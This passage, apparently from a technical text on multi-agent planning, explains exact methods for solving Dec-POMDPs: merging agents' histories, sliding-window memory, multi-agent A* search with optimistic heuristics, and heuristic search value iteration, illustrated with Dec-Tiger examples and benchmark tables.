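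The planner therefore keeps the merged list from the previous stage, extends each entry by each possible observation, and tests only those extensions. When two entries merge, it adds their probabilities. It deletes any history that cannot occur.

While both Dec-Tiger agents keep listening, only the number of growls from the left matters, so after t rounds each agent has t + 1 merged histories instead of 2^t:

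| Rounds of listening | Histories per agent | After merging | Joint rules without merging | Joint rules with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6,561 | 729 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | about 43 million | 6,561 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 59,049 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | about 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 531,441 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | about 10⁹⁷⁷ | about 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |

At the tenth round, the planner extends 10 merged histories to 20 and merges these into 11. Testing the 20 takes at most 32,000 comparisons of probabilities, while testing all 1,024 unmerged histories could take more than four billion. With merging, the number of joint rules still grows ninefold each round, but this growth is exponential instead of doubly exponential.

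Opening a door allows more merging. The agent that opened it knows that the next growl it hears will be random, so the two extensions of its history merge. If the joint policy has an agent open a door at the first stage, each agent has only one merged history at the next stage, and the team has 9 joint rules instead of 81. But if agent 1 opens a door only after hearing left, agent 2 cannot tell whether the problem has reset. The next growl agent 2 hears is still informative in the runs where agent 1 listened, so the two extensions of agent 2's history stay separate.

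*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) extends this grouping of private histories to teams that share information along a hierarchy.

### Measured gains

Oliehoek and colleagues ran the same exact search with and without merging, allowing one hour and 2 GB of memory per run. The search is a form of multi-agent A*, which uses optimistic estimates of value to decide which partial joint policy to extend next. The last two columns give the number of joint histories at the final stage of the longest problem solved with merging:

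| Benchmark | Longest horizon without merging | Longest horizon with merging | All joint histories | Merged joint histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 4 | 5 | 256 | 40 on average |
| Small grid | 3 | 4 | 64 | 20 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 3 | 625 | 25 |
| Firefighting | 4 | 6 (5 failed) | 1,024 | 10 |
| Hotel | 2 | 9 | about 4.3 billion | 16 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 60 | about 3 × 10³⁵ | at most 4 |
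| Broadcast channel | 5 | 900 (800 failed) | about 10⁵⁴¹ | 1 |

On four-stage Dec-Tiger, merging cut the search time from 563 seconds to 0.27 seconds. With five stages, an average of 40 joint histories remained. This is more than the 5 × 5 = 25 that would remain if the agents always listened, because the search also considers partial policies under which fewer histories merge. The counts for some problems are lower than those in the 2009 paper, where a programming mistake left some equivalent histories unmerged.

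The Hotel benchmark, in which travel agents assign customers to hotels, has independent transitions and observations. If the agents' starting states are also independent, the test reduces to whether two histories give the same belief about the agent's own local state. Each Hotel agent observes its local state exactly, and there are four possible local states, so 4 × 4 = 16 joint histories remain after merging. The algorithm exploits this structure without the designer having to identify it beforehand. For most other problems, the only way to learn how much will merge is to run the algorithm.

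Firefighting gained the least at short horizons. No histories merged in any problem of up to five stages, and the four-stage search took 951 seconds instead of 1,002. The five-stage search ran out of memory, but the six-stage search finished in 0.08 seconds. The optimal six-stage policy starts by sending both firefighters to the middle house, where together they are certain to put out the fire, so their observations add no information and their histories merge. The optimal five-stage policy sends them to different houses, where their observations are informative.

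Merging also helped a little with larger teams. In a variant where each firefighter can reach only two houses, the search handled five agents without merging and six with it, though only for two stages.

### What merging revealed about the broadcast channel

In the broadcast channel problem, two agents send messages over a shared channel, and the messages collide if both agents send at once. Each agent gets a noisy signal of whether there was a collision. Each agent has two actions and two observations, so the six-stage problem has about 8.5 × 10³⁷ joint policies and looks like a serious test of coordination.

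Oliehoek and colleagues found that each agent's histories merged into one at every stage. The observations depend only on the agents' actions and give no other information about the new state. At the first stage each agent has only the empty history, so the joint policy fixes both actions and the agents can predict them with certainty. The observation that follows therefore tells them nothing new, and all of an agent's histories at the next stage merge. The same argument applies at every later stage.

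An optimal policy for this problem is therefore a fixed sequence of actions for each agent, and at six stages there are only 4⁶ = 4,096 pairs of sequences. Researchers had used the problem as a standard benchmark since 2004. Success on it at long horizons is no evidence that a solver can handle private information.

Even here, the search does not get steadily harder as the horizon grows. It took 11.6 seconds for 600 stages and half a second for 700, ran out of memory at 800, and took 9.6 seconds for 900. Oliehoek and colleagues attribute this to some horizons having many nearly optimal joint policies, which the search must work through before ruling them out.

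### Merging histories that are only similar

In many problems, few histories are exactly equivalent, so several methods merge histories that are only similar. In 2005, Rosemary Emery-Montemerlo and her colleagues did this by comparing the estimated payoffs of an agent's actions after each history. Any bound on the resulting error applies to the estimates, so it does not limit how far the joint policy falls short of the optimum.

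Oliehoek and colleagues suggest two other measures: how close the distributions in the exact test are, or whether two histories give the agent the same belief over states, ignoring its partner. Merging by the second measure can reduce the expected reward. Suppose agent 1 in Dec-Tiger could also observe which growl its partner heard. After one round, "I heard left, my partner heard right" and the reverse both make the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. If the partner opens the door opposite the growl it heard, agent 1 should open the same door, for an expected reward of −15. After merging the two cases, agent 1 no longer knows which door that is, and the best it can do is listen, for an expected reward of −46.

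Similar histories may also become less similar as they grow, so errors can accumulate when the planner extends merged histories. Merging again from the full set of histories at each stage might avoid this, but that set grows exponentially.

### Keeping only the last few observations

With sliding-window memory, an agent's action depends only on the stage and its last k observations. For 100-stage Dec-Tiger with k = 2, each agent's policy has 395 entries, while a full policy tree has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 nodes. Remembering two observations is enough for the agents to repeat the three-stage routine, and doing so for 100 stages, with one extra listen, gives a value of 169.30. With k = 3, they can also use the four-stage routine once, which raises the value to 170.91.

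The planner can still compute the exact value of a window policy, which is a lower bound on the optimum, but it no longer has a general guarantee of how close the two are. In the tiling problem, an agent whose window is too short to hold all 20 digits of its position must name the same tile for many different cells, and the penalty for a wrong tile can be arbitrarily large.

Merging can also shrink windows, and in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Wietze Koops, Sebastian Junges and Nils Jansen show how to do this with no loss beyond what the window itself causes. The exact test does not carry over directly, because a window drops older observations. Suppose k = 2 and the windows XY and XZ give the same distribution over states and the partner's histories. After another Y they become YY and ZY. But the window YY could also come from the history YYY, and ZY from YZY, and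 these histories may give different distributions. The merged windows could then need different actions.

Koops and colleagues therefore merge two windows only if every window with the same ending passes a stricter test. The distributions must match given the whole window and still match as the agent forgets its oldest observations one by one. Each merged group then contains all the windows with a particular ending, so merging shortens the memory wherever older observations don't matter. These groups carry forward from stage to stage, and the best policy that uses them has the same value as the best policy that uses full windows.

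The stricter test rules out the merge that works so well in Dec-Tiger, because the order of the growls determines which one the agent forgets first. With k = 2, for example, another growl from the left turns "left, right" into "right, left", but turns "right, left" into "left, left".

The table shows the largest number of windows that one agent has at any stage of a good ten-stage policy with k = 3:

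| Benchmark | All windows | Windows that can occur | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Box pushing | 125 | 30 | 30 |
| Mars rovers | 512 | 38 | 34 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 729 | 111 | 9 |
| Hotel | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| Recycling robots | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Broadcast channel | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Compared with only dropping impossible windows, merging made the search 4 times faster on Hotel and recycling robots, 8 times faster on the 3 × 3 grid and 50 times faster on the broadcast channel. Where nothing merged, the tests for merging made the search take about 10% longer on box pushing and 50% longer on Dec-Tiger.

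Probability-based clustering reduces the number of windows further by merging all those that share an ending whose probability is at most some threshold. Suppose a Dec-Tiger agent has listened three times, with k = 3 and a threshold of 0.2. The ending "left, right" has probability 0.1275, so "left, left, right" and "right, left, right" merge, although the tiger is probably on the left after the first and on the right after the second. The ending "left, left" has probability 0.3725, so the windows with that ending stay separate. By symmetry, the eight windows become six. In the four-stage problem, this happens not to lower the value, because the optimal policy opens a door only when all three growls agree and so listens after every merged window.

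In general, such merging can produce a worse policy than the best one with full windows. Merging a group with probability p and m stages left can reduce the expected total reward by at most p · m · (R_max − R_min), but with p = 0.2 and ten stages left in Dec-Tiger, this bound is 242 for a single group.

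## Searching forward for an optimal joint policy

Even after merging histories, the planner has 729 joint rules to choose from at stage 2 of Dec-Tiger, and it can't judge an early rule without considering the later ones. It can still skip most sequences of rules if it proves that no completion of a partial joint policy beats a joint policy it already has. The strongest exact solvers for Dec-POMDPs do this with a form of A* search.

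### A* search and its stopping rule

A* is a general search method that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. It keeps an open list of partial solutions and scores each one with an optimistic estimate of the value of the best complete solution that can be built from it. At each step, it extends the partial solution with the highest score.

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2005), in *MAA\**, applied this method to Dec-POMDPs. In their multi-agent A* (MAA*), each node of the search tree is a partial joint policy φ, which covers the first t stages. The algorithm runs as follows:

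1. Put the empty policy on the open list.
2. Remove the node with the highest score.
3. If it is a complete joint policy, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise create its children, one for each possible joint rule at the next stage. Score them, add them to the list and go back to step 2.

The score has two parts:

> score(φ) = expected reward of φ over its first t stages + H(φ)

The planner computes the reward from the first t stages exactly. H(φ) is a heuristic estimate of the reward the team can still collect in the remaining h − t stages. It must be admissible, meaning it is never less than the most the team can collect in those stages. In route planning, where A* looks for the shortest path, an admissible estimate must instead never be too high. For a complete joint policy H is 0, so the score is the policy's exact value.

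Suppose the search removes a complete joint policy π from the list. Any other joint policy π′ is either still on the list or extends some node on it. That node's score is at least V(π′) because the heuristic is admissible, and at most V(π) because π had the highest score. So V(π′) ≤ V(π), and π is optimal.

Koops (2024), in *A\* Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, points out that at any moment in the search, the highest score on the open list is an upper bound on the optimal value. A planner that runs out of time can therefore report the best complete policy it has found and a bound on how much better the optimum could be.

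### Three optimistic estimates

The usual heuristics are the optimal values of easier problems, in which the team has more information than it really does. Three are standard, and they differ in what the team knows:

- Q-MDP: the agents see the state.
- Q-POMDP: the agents share all their observations at once.
- Q-BG: each agent sees its own observation at once and everyone else's one stage later. "BG" stands for Bayesian game.

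Q-BG, Q-POMDP and Q-MDP assume the team has extra information. The team can always ignore it, so none of these values can be lower than the true optimum. Assuming less extra information gives a lower and therefore tighter estimate, so Q-BG ≤ Q-POMDP ≤ Q-MDP.

In two-stage Dec-Tiger, a team that can see the tiger opens the treasure door together at both stages, so the Q-MDP value is 2 × 20 = 40.

The other two estimates are the values of teams whose agents share the growls they hear, either immediately or one stage late. The two-stage value for Q-POMDP is 10.815, the sum of three terms: −2 for listening, 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 = 13.325 from opening a door together when the growls agree, and 0.255 × −2 = −0.51 from listening again when they don't.

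Q-BG gives −4, the true optimum, because late growls are useless in two stages. With three stages it is too high as well:

| Heuristic | 2 stages | 3 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Q-MDP | 40 | 60 |
| Q-POMDP | 10.82 | 13.02 |
| Q-BG | −4 | 8.82 |
| True optimum | −4 | 5.19 |

The planner computes all three by working backwards from the last stage. For a belief b over states and a joint action a, the recursions for Q-POMDP and Q-BG are

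> Q-POMDP(b, a) = R(b, a) + Σ Pr(o | b, a) · max over a′ of Q-POMDP(b′, a′)
>
> Q-BG(b, a) = R(b, a) + max over β of Σ Pr(o | b, a) · Q-BG(b′, β(o))

where R(b, a) is the expected reward, the sums run over joint observations o, and b′ is the belief after a and o. In Q-POMDP the maximum is inside the sum, so the team picks a joint action for each joint observation. In Q-BG it is outside, and β must consist of a separate rule for each agent, from its own latest observation to an action.

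Tighter heuristics take more computation. Q-MDP needs one number per state, joint action and stage, so its computation grows linearly with the horizon. Q-POMDP needs a value for every joint belief the team could reach, and the number of joint action-observation histories grows exponentially. Dec-Tiger has 9 × 4 = 36 combinations of joint action and joint observation per stage, or about 60 million histories after five stages. Many of these histories lead to the same belief, so Koops avoids most of the computation by storing one value per belief. For six-stage Dec-Tiger, his program computes Q-POMDP in under a second, while the MADP Toolbox, which stores a value for every history, takes 80 seconds.

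Q-BG adds a maximisation over β for every belief and joint action. Dec-Tiger has only 3⁴ = 81 choices of β, but the Mars rover benchmark, with six actions and eight observations per agent, has 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion. Koops lists only the first agent's 6⁸ rules, about 1.7 million, and, with each rule fixed, finds the other agent's best action for each observation separately. This method computes Q-BG for seven-stage Mars in 6 seconds, while the toolbox ran out of memory with three stages.

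The Q-BG score can also rise as the search goes deeper. In the two-stage problem, the empty policy scores −4. If the planner then recomputes Q-BG for "both listen" from each possible joint belief, the score is 10.82, because the calculation assumes the agents have already shared the growls they just heard. A child's best completion cannot be better than its parent's, so the planner can safely keep the lower of the two scores.

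### Why one node can have too many children

Three-stage Dec-Tiger, searched with Q-MDP and without merging, shows where the time goes. These are the nine nodes after the first stage:

| First joint action | Number of nodes | Reward | Estimate for two more stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | 1 | −2 | 40 | 38 |
| Both open the same door | 2 | −15 | 40 | 25 |
| One opens, one listens | 4 | −46 | 40 | −6 |
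| They open different doors | 2 | −100 | 40 | −60 |

The search must expand every node whose score exceeds the optimum of 5.19. Here these are the top three nodes, which have 81 children each. Sixteen of those 243 children score above 5.19. The highest-scoring child, in which both agents listen twice, has a score of 16, and its 6,561 children include the optimal joint policy.

At that point the planner has scored 9 + 243 + 6,561 = 6,813 joint policies and has found the optimum, but it can't yet prove that it is optimal. The next node on the list scores 13.25. In it, one agent opens a door after one of the two growls, and otherwise both agents listen. The planner has to expand this node and 14 others, scoring another 98,415 joint policies, before no score above 5.19 remains. The total is 105,228, the number that Szer and colleagues report, and about 94% of it comes from proving optimality.

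With Q-POMDP, only one node at each stage scores above 5.19, and the total falls to 9 + 81 + 6,561 = 6,651. No heuristic could reduce this further if the planner creates all the children of each node it expands, because it must expand at least one node at every stage. Most of the total is the 6,561 children of a single stage-2 node, and nodes at later stages have far more children. Sven Seuken and Zilberstein concluded in 2008 that MAA* can at best solve problems one stage longer than exhaustive search can.

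In Szer and colleagues' experiments, the four-stage Dec-Tiger search scored 944,512,102 joint policies, and runs of that length took up to several hours. The open list never held more than 19,752 entries, because the planner needs to keep only the best complete policy, so memory was not the problem. The algorithm created children one at a time but in no useful order, so it could stop early only if a child happened to score as high as its parent.

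### A one-stage game at every node

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis generalised MAA* in 2008 by treating the choice of the next joint rule as a small problem of its own, which a planner can solve without listing every rule. Their algorithm is generalised MAA*, or GMAA*. The small problem is a collaborative Bayesian game, a one-shot decision by agents with a shared payoff and private information. As Oliehoek and colleagues define it, the game consists of:

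- the agents and their joint actions;
- a set of types for each agent, where a type is the agent's private information, in this case its history;
- the probability of each joint type, meaning each combination of the agents' types;
- a payoff u(θ, a) for each joint type θ and joint action a.

The payoff is the expected immediate reward plus an optimistic estimate of what follows, which the planner takes from one of the three heuristics. A policy β for the game gives each agent an action for each of its types, so it is the same thing as a joint decision rule. Its value is

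> Σ Pr(θ) · u(θ, β(θ)), summed over all joint types θ.

Adding this value to the reward from the earlier stages gives the score of the corresponding child.

Suppose both Dec-Tiger agents have listened once and one stage remains. There is no future to estimate, so the payoffs are exact expected rewards:

| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Probability | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Best joint action | Payoff |
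|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.3725 | 0.97 | Both open right | 17.89 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 | 0.50 | Both listen | −2 |
| Right | Left | 0.1275 | 0.50 | Both listen | −2 |
| Right | Right | 0.3725 | 0.03 | Both open left | 17.89 |

If the agents could take the best joint action in every row, the game would be worth 12.815. But agent 1 cannot tell the top row from the one below it, so it must act the same way in both. Among the 81 joint rules that satisfy this constraint, the best is for both agents to listen whatever they observe, which is worth −2.

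Finding the best policy for such a game is NP-complete. A planner could solve the game at each stage and keep only the best child, as Rosemary Emery-Montemerlo and her colleagues did, or the k best. In three-stage Dec-Tiger, keeping only the best child leads to the optimal joint policy. This search doesn't prove that the policy is optimal, though, and on other problems it may discard the children that lead to an optimal one.

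### Creating children only when needed

Incremental expansion, which Spaan, Oliehoek and Christopher Amato introduced in 2011, still guarantees an optimal joint policy. The planner creates a node's best child first and leaves the node on the open list, but lowers its score to that child's. No remaining child can score higher, so the lowered score is still an upper bound for them. The planner creates the next-best child only if the node reaches the top of the list again.

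With Q-POMDP, three-stage Dec-Tiger then requires only five children:

1. The empty policy's best child is "both listen", with a score of 13.02.
2. The best child of "both listen" is to listen again, which also scores 13.02.
3. The best child of "both listen twice" is a complete joint policy worth 5.19.
4. The node "both listen" still has a score of 13.02, so the planner creates its next-best child. This scores 0.8, so the planner discards the node.
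5. The empty policy also still has a score of 13.02. Its next-best child, in which both agents open the same door, scores −4.2. The open list is now empty, which proves that 5.19 is optimal.

To generate children in order, the planner runs a second A* search inside each game. This search fixes a joint action for one joint type at a time and assumes the best possible joint action for those not yet fixed. In the game above, the starting estimate is 12.815. Choosing "both open right" after two left growls and "both open left" after two right growls leaves the estimate unchanged. But these choices also determine what each agent does when the growls differ, and in that case the agents open different doors. The estimate therefore falls to −12.175, and the inner search tries other choices.

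The combination of GMAA* with lossless merging and incremental expansion is called GMAA*-ICE. It was the first method to solve six-stage Dec-Tiger.

### One action for one history at a time

*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) removes the inner search by using a tree in which each step fixes one agent's action after one history. The planner goes through the histories in a fixed order, first by stage, then by agent. In Dec-Tiger every node has three children, however late the stage.

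In return, the tree becomes much deeper. Three-stage Dec-Tiger has 14 levels instead of three, because each of the two agents has seven histories, and six-stage Dec-Tiger has 126. At stage 2, the planner needs at least eight steps, which create 24 nodes, while MAA* would create 6,561. Merging histories shortens the tree, so that six steps are enough at this stage.

Small steps do not make the search efficient by themselves. With the same heuristic (one that never rises along a branch), small-step search expands every partial policy that MAA* would have to expand, as well as the ones in between. It avoids creating the many children with low scores. Koops compared small-step search with GMAA*-ICE on six-stage Dec-Tiger, using the same heuristics for both. The times exclude computing the heuristic:

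| Heuristic | GMAA*-ICE | Small-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Q-MDP | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Q-POMDP | 164 s | 744 s |
| Q-BG | 15 s | 68 s |

GMAA*-ICE was more than four times faster on this problem, but small-step search solved more stages on others. On Mars, it solved seven stages, while GMAA*-ICE solved only four. On Dec-Tiger, changing the heuristic made far more difference than changing the search tree.

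Koops and colleagues therefore paired small steps with a tighter heuristic. They suppose that the agents share their first d observations and nothing after that. For each possible joint history ō of length d, the team then faces a shorter Dec-POMDP that starts from a known belief:

> H_d(φ) = reward over the first d stages + Σ Pr(ō) · (best value of the remaining h − d stages from belief b_ō)

Any actions φ has already fixed for later stages stay fixed. The planner solves the shorter problems with the same algorithm, so the method is called recursive small-step MAA*, or RS-MAA*. Szer and colleagues had already proposed a recursive heuristic, but theirs reveals the state instead of the observations, which gives a looser estimate.

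In three-stage Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents have listened twice. If they share both rounds of growls, the score is 13.02. If they share only the first round, the growls agree with probability 0.745, and opening a door together at the last stage is then worth 17.89. If the growls disagree, it is best to listen again, for a reward of −2. The score is −4 + 0.745 × 17.89 − 0.255 × 2 = 8.82, which is closer to the optimal value of 5.19. Sharing less therefore tightens the estimate, but the remaining problems are longer and harder to solve.

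The planner can stop an inner search early and use the highest score on its open list, because that score is always an upper bound. Koops and colleagues stop after 200 nodes, or sooner if the estimate has dropped far below the parent's. Koops proves that stopping after one node gives exactly Q-POMDP, so the node limit sets how much work the planner does to improve on that estimate.

In an experiment on Dec-Tiger, the eight-stage problem took 2 seconds with d = 3 and early stopping. Without early stopping it took 40 seconds, and with d = 1 it took 3,355 seconds. Without merging, the search ran out of memory at seven stages.

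### Which exact solver goes furthest

Koops and colleagues ran RS-MAA* against GMAA*-ICE with a limit of one hour and 16 GB of memory per run. The table gives the longest horizon each solved among those they list, using the best of three heuristic settings for GMAA*-ICE and of two for RS-MAA*:

| Benchmark | GMAA*-ICE | Time | RS-MAA* | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 6 | 16 s | 12 | 762 s |
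| Mars rovers | 4 | 8 s | 9 | 160 s |
| Small grid | 4 | 5 s | 6 | 96 s |
| 3 × 3 grid | 5 | 3 s | 6 | 12 s |
| Box pushing | 4 | 131 s | 4 | 9 s |
| Firefighting, 4 houses | 3 | 567 s | 4 | 137 s |
| Firefighting, 3 houses | 7 | 33 s | 6 | 281 s |
| Recycling robots | 80 | 68 s | 1,500 | 113 s |
| Hotel | 2,000 | 832 s | 2,000 | 557 s |
| Broadcast channel | 500 | 385 s | 500 | 3,016 s |

These results depend on the settings. With d = 2 instead of 3, RS-MAA* solved five-stage box pushing in 6 seconds. With a limit of 25 nodes per inner search, it solved the broadcast channel for 2,000 stages in 1,342 seconds. The long horizons in the last three rows are possible because merging leaves only a few histories per agent at each stage.

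GMAA*-ICE remains a better choice than RS-MAA* for the three-house firefighting problem. In Koops's later tests, it solved 1,000 stages in 7 seconds using the Q-MDP heuristic, while RS-MAA* ran out of memory at seven stages. Few histories merge in the five-stage version, so it takes a lot of computation to solve, and RS-MAA* has to solve five-stage problems to compute its heuristic for longer ones.

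In March 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues still named RS-MAA* the state-of-the-art exact solver. A solver by Dibangoye and colleagues, which guarantees only a value within 0.01 of the optimum, reached ten stages on Mars, box pushing and both grids. RS-MAA* reached fewer stages on all four, although Koops and colleagues could compare only published figures because no implementation was available.

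### How the search fails

A program may run out of time or memory computing the heuristic, before it expands a single node. The MADP Toolbox fails this way with Q-BG on Mars at every horizon. On the five-stage small grid, the toolbox also ran out of memory computing Q-POMDP. Koops's version, with one value per belief, took 2 seconds, and the search then took 1 second. Before looking for more memory, a designer should try a heuristic that takes less computation or one that the program computes during the search.

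A loose heuristic can keep the search from finishing. The highest score on the open list falls slowly and stays well above the value of the best complete policy, while the list fills with short partial policies. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** compares this behaviour to breadth-first search, which explores all the short policies before any long ones. For example, on six-stage Dec-Tiger with Q-MDP, the search starts from an estimate of 120 although the optimum is 10.38, and both solvers in Koops's comparison ran out of memory.

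A loose heuristic slows the search especially when many histories are unlikely. Suppose an agent has 20 histories so rare that choosing the second-best action after any one of them lowers the value by only 0.01. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose between the best and second-best actions, and the worst of them loses 0.2. If the heuristic overestimates by more than 0.2, all million score above the optimum and the planner has to examine every one.

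The planner can also immediately discard a last-stage action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do. In four-stage box pushing, where a robot next to a small box can always earn a reward by pushing it, this test cut the number of nodes expanded in Koops's search from 682,683 to 184. On most of the other benchmarks it removed nothing and made the search up to 40% slower.

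As on the broadcast channel, a longer horizon is not always harder: RS-MAA* took 628 seconds on ten-stage Dec-Tiger and 249 on eleven stages.

When an exact search fails to finish, the value of its best complete policy is still a lower bound on the optimal value, and the highest score among its open nodes is an upper bound. If the gap between these bounds is too wide, the planner can use variants of MAA* that don't prove optimality. PF-MAA* searches only for good policies and limits how many nodes it explores at each stage. TR-MAA* computes only upper bounds, using a heuristic that assumes the state is revealed at regular intervals.

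## Solving the reformulated problem with single-agent methods

A forward search scores every partial joint policy separately, even when two of them lead to nearly the same plan-time statistic. Single-agent POMDP solvers can run on the NOMDP by treating this statistic as the belief and a joint decision rule as the action. Because the NOMDP's value function is convex, they can reuse work done for one statistic when they evaluate similar ones.

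### Closing the gap between two bounds

One such solver is heuristic search value iteration, which Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, describe for a single agent. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value function and tightens them only at beliefs that it reaches from the initial one. Dibangoye and colleagues adapted it to Dec-POMDPs as feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI). The solver makes repeated passes through the stages:

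1. Start at b₀.
2. At each stage, choose the joint rule δ that maximises r(σ, δ) + U(σ′), where U is the upper bound, and move to the next statistic σ′.
3. Turn back at the last stage, or earlier if the two bounds already meet. On the way back, update both bounds at every statistic visited.
4. Stop when the bounds at b₀ differ by at most ε.

The single-agent version also has to decide which observation to follow at each step, which is unnecessary here because the planner observes nothing.

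The lower bound at σ is the highest Σ σ(s, ō) · v(s, ō) over a set of lists v, to which each pass adds more. The upper bound consists of values at the statistics visited so far, plus the value the team would have if it could see the state. Elsewhere the planner interpolates. Suppose it has an upper bound u at σ and wants one at σ′. It finds the largest weight w with which σ fits inside σ′, which is the smallest ratio σ′(s, ō)/σ(s, ō) over the entries where σ is positive. Convexity then gives

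> U(σ′) = w · u + (1 − w) · (upper bound on the value of the rest).

Solving two-stage Dec-Tiger takes two passes. Before the first, the upper bound on the value after one stage is 20 everywhere, because a team that could see the tiger would open the treasure door. The upper bound at the first stage is therefore −2 + 20 = 18 for listening together and −15 + 20 = 5 for opening a door together. Listening has the higher bound, so the first pass starts with it. The best decision rule for the last stage is then to listen again, which earns −2, so the bound for listening first drops from 18 to its exact value of −4.

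Opening a door leads to the uniform statistic, which the planner hasn't visited. This statistic is a mixture in which the listening statistic has weight 0.125/0.36125 = 0.346, so the upper bound there is 0.346 × (−2) + 0.654 × 20 = 12.39. Opening a door together therefore scores −15 + 12.39 = −2.61, which is above −4, so the planner tries it on the second pass. It finds that the uniform statistic is also worth −2 and lowers the score to −17. Both bounds at b₀ are now −4, so the planner stops.

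This example uses Oliehoek's smaller statistic. Dibangoye and colleagues use a larger one, in which statistics that follow different first actions have no entries in common and the weight w is 0. With their interpolation rule, the search would need a third pass here, because it has to try each door separately. They prove that FB-HSVI finds an optimal joint policy in finite time.

### Finding the best joint rule

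Each step of a pass requires a maximisation over joint rules, of which Dec-Tiger has 6,561 at stage 2. Dibangoye and colleagues avoid listing them by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For one list v from the next stage's lower bound, the planner first computes what each joint action contributes after each joint history:

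> w(ō, a) = Σ σ(s, ō) · [R(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(o | a, s′) · v(s′, ō·o)]

In the usual form of the program, a variable xᵢ is 1 if agent i takes action aᵢ after history ōᵢ and 0 otherwise, and a variable y does the same for joint actions and joint histories. The planner maximises Σ w(ō, a) · y(ō, a) subject to two conditions:

- For each history of each agent, the xᵢ sum to 1 over the agent's actions.
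- For each joint history, the y of all joint actions in which agent i takes aᵢ sum to xᵢ(ōᵢ, aᵢ).

The second condition makes an agent act the same way in every joint history that looks the same to it.

At stage 2 of Dec-Tiger, the program has 24 0-or-1 variables and 144 others. At stage 4 it has 96 and 2,304, while there are about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joint rules. A general-purpose solver discards large groups of rules at once by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the value of any rule in the group. In the worst case the solver still has to try exponentially many combinations, and the planner needs a separate program for every list.

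### Recognising histories across statistics

FB-HSVI also merges histories. To apply a list from one statistic at another, the planner must repeatedly check which group a history belongs to. The exact test for merging is slow because it compares probabilities for every state and every partner history. Dibangoye and colleagues therefore merge two histories only if they pass the exact test and also end in the same m actions and observations. The planner can then find a history's group by comparing only the last m actions and observations.

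As with the sliding windows of Koops and colleagues, the extra condition keeps "left, right" and "right, left" separate in Dec-Tiger.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes FB-HSVI as efficient on problems with compact structure but still exponential, and warns that its finite windows give suboptimal policies when older observations matter. The warning applies to a solver that fixes the window length m in advance. Merging loses nothing if m is long enough for the exact test to hold within every group.

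### One agent's rule at a time

The integer program is slow because it chooses every agent's rule together. Peralez and colleagues choose them in turn. Writing Q(σ, δ₁, δ₂) for the best value the team can reach after rules δ₁ and δ₂, they start from the identity

> max over (δ₁, δ₂) of Q(σ, δ₁, δ₂) = max over δ₁ of [ max over δ₂ of Q(σ, δ₁, δ₂) ].

One can find the largest number in a table by taking the largest in each row and then the largest of those. Similarly, the planner scores each rule for agent 1 by what the team can achieve when agent 2 uses the best rule to go with it, so it can choose agent 1's rule first and still find the best pair. The order of the agents doesn't matter.

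The agents still act simultaneously, because the sequence exists only in the planner's calculation. Each stage becomes n steps, one per agent, so a problem with n agents and h stages has n · h steps. In each of the first n − 1 steps, the planner only fixes a rule. The stage's entire reward, the change of state and the new observations all come in the last step.

The new statistic is a distribution over states, joint histories and the actions already fixed for the current stage. In Dec-Tiger after one round of listening, the entry "tiger left, both heard left" has probability 0.36125. If the planner chooses the rule that agent 1 opens the door opposite the growl it heard, the entry becomes "tiger left, both heard left, agent 1 opens right", with the same probability. There are still eight entries, because a deterministic rule adds one action to each. Peralez and colleagues prove that this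 statistic is sufficient for optimal planning and that the value function is still piecewise linear and convex.

The steps are cheap because each concerns one agent. A list v for the next step already assumes a rule for every later agent and a plan for every later stage. Agent i's best action after history ōᵢ is then the one that maximises

> Σ σ(s, ō) · v(s, ō, aᵢ), summed over the states and the other agents' histories.

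None of agent i's other histories appears in this sum, so the planner can choose an action for each history separately. In the last stage of two-stage Dec-Tiger, suppose it has two lists, one in which agent 2 always listens and one in which agent 2 opens the door away from its growl. With the first, agent 1 does best to listen, for −2. With the second, agent 1 also does best to listen, for −7.5. The planner keeps the first pair of rules, which is optimal, after comparing 12 numbers instead of 81 joint rules. The difference grows quickly:

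| Stage | Histories per agent | Joint rules per list | Numbers compared per list, one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 81 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,561 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | about 43 million | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 96 |

Doubling the number of steps is a small price for this.

### Why the problem is still hard

The computation needed for a step is polynomial in the size of the statistic and the number of lists, but neither of these is polynomial in the size of the Dec-POMDP. If histories aren't merged, the Dec-Tiger statistic has 524,288 entries at the tenth stage and about 8 × 10⁵⁹ at the hundredth, so a solver has to merge or shorten histories to get that far.

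The planner may also need a very large number of lists. A step finds the best reply to the rules that a list assumes for the other agents, so with too few lists, the planner may miss the best pair of rules. To be certain of finding that pair at stage 4 of Dec-Tiger, it might need one list for each of agent 2's 3¹⁶ rules, about 43 million. Fast steps don't change the fact that choosing rules for a single stage is already NP-complete.

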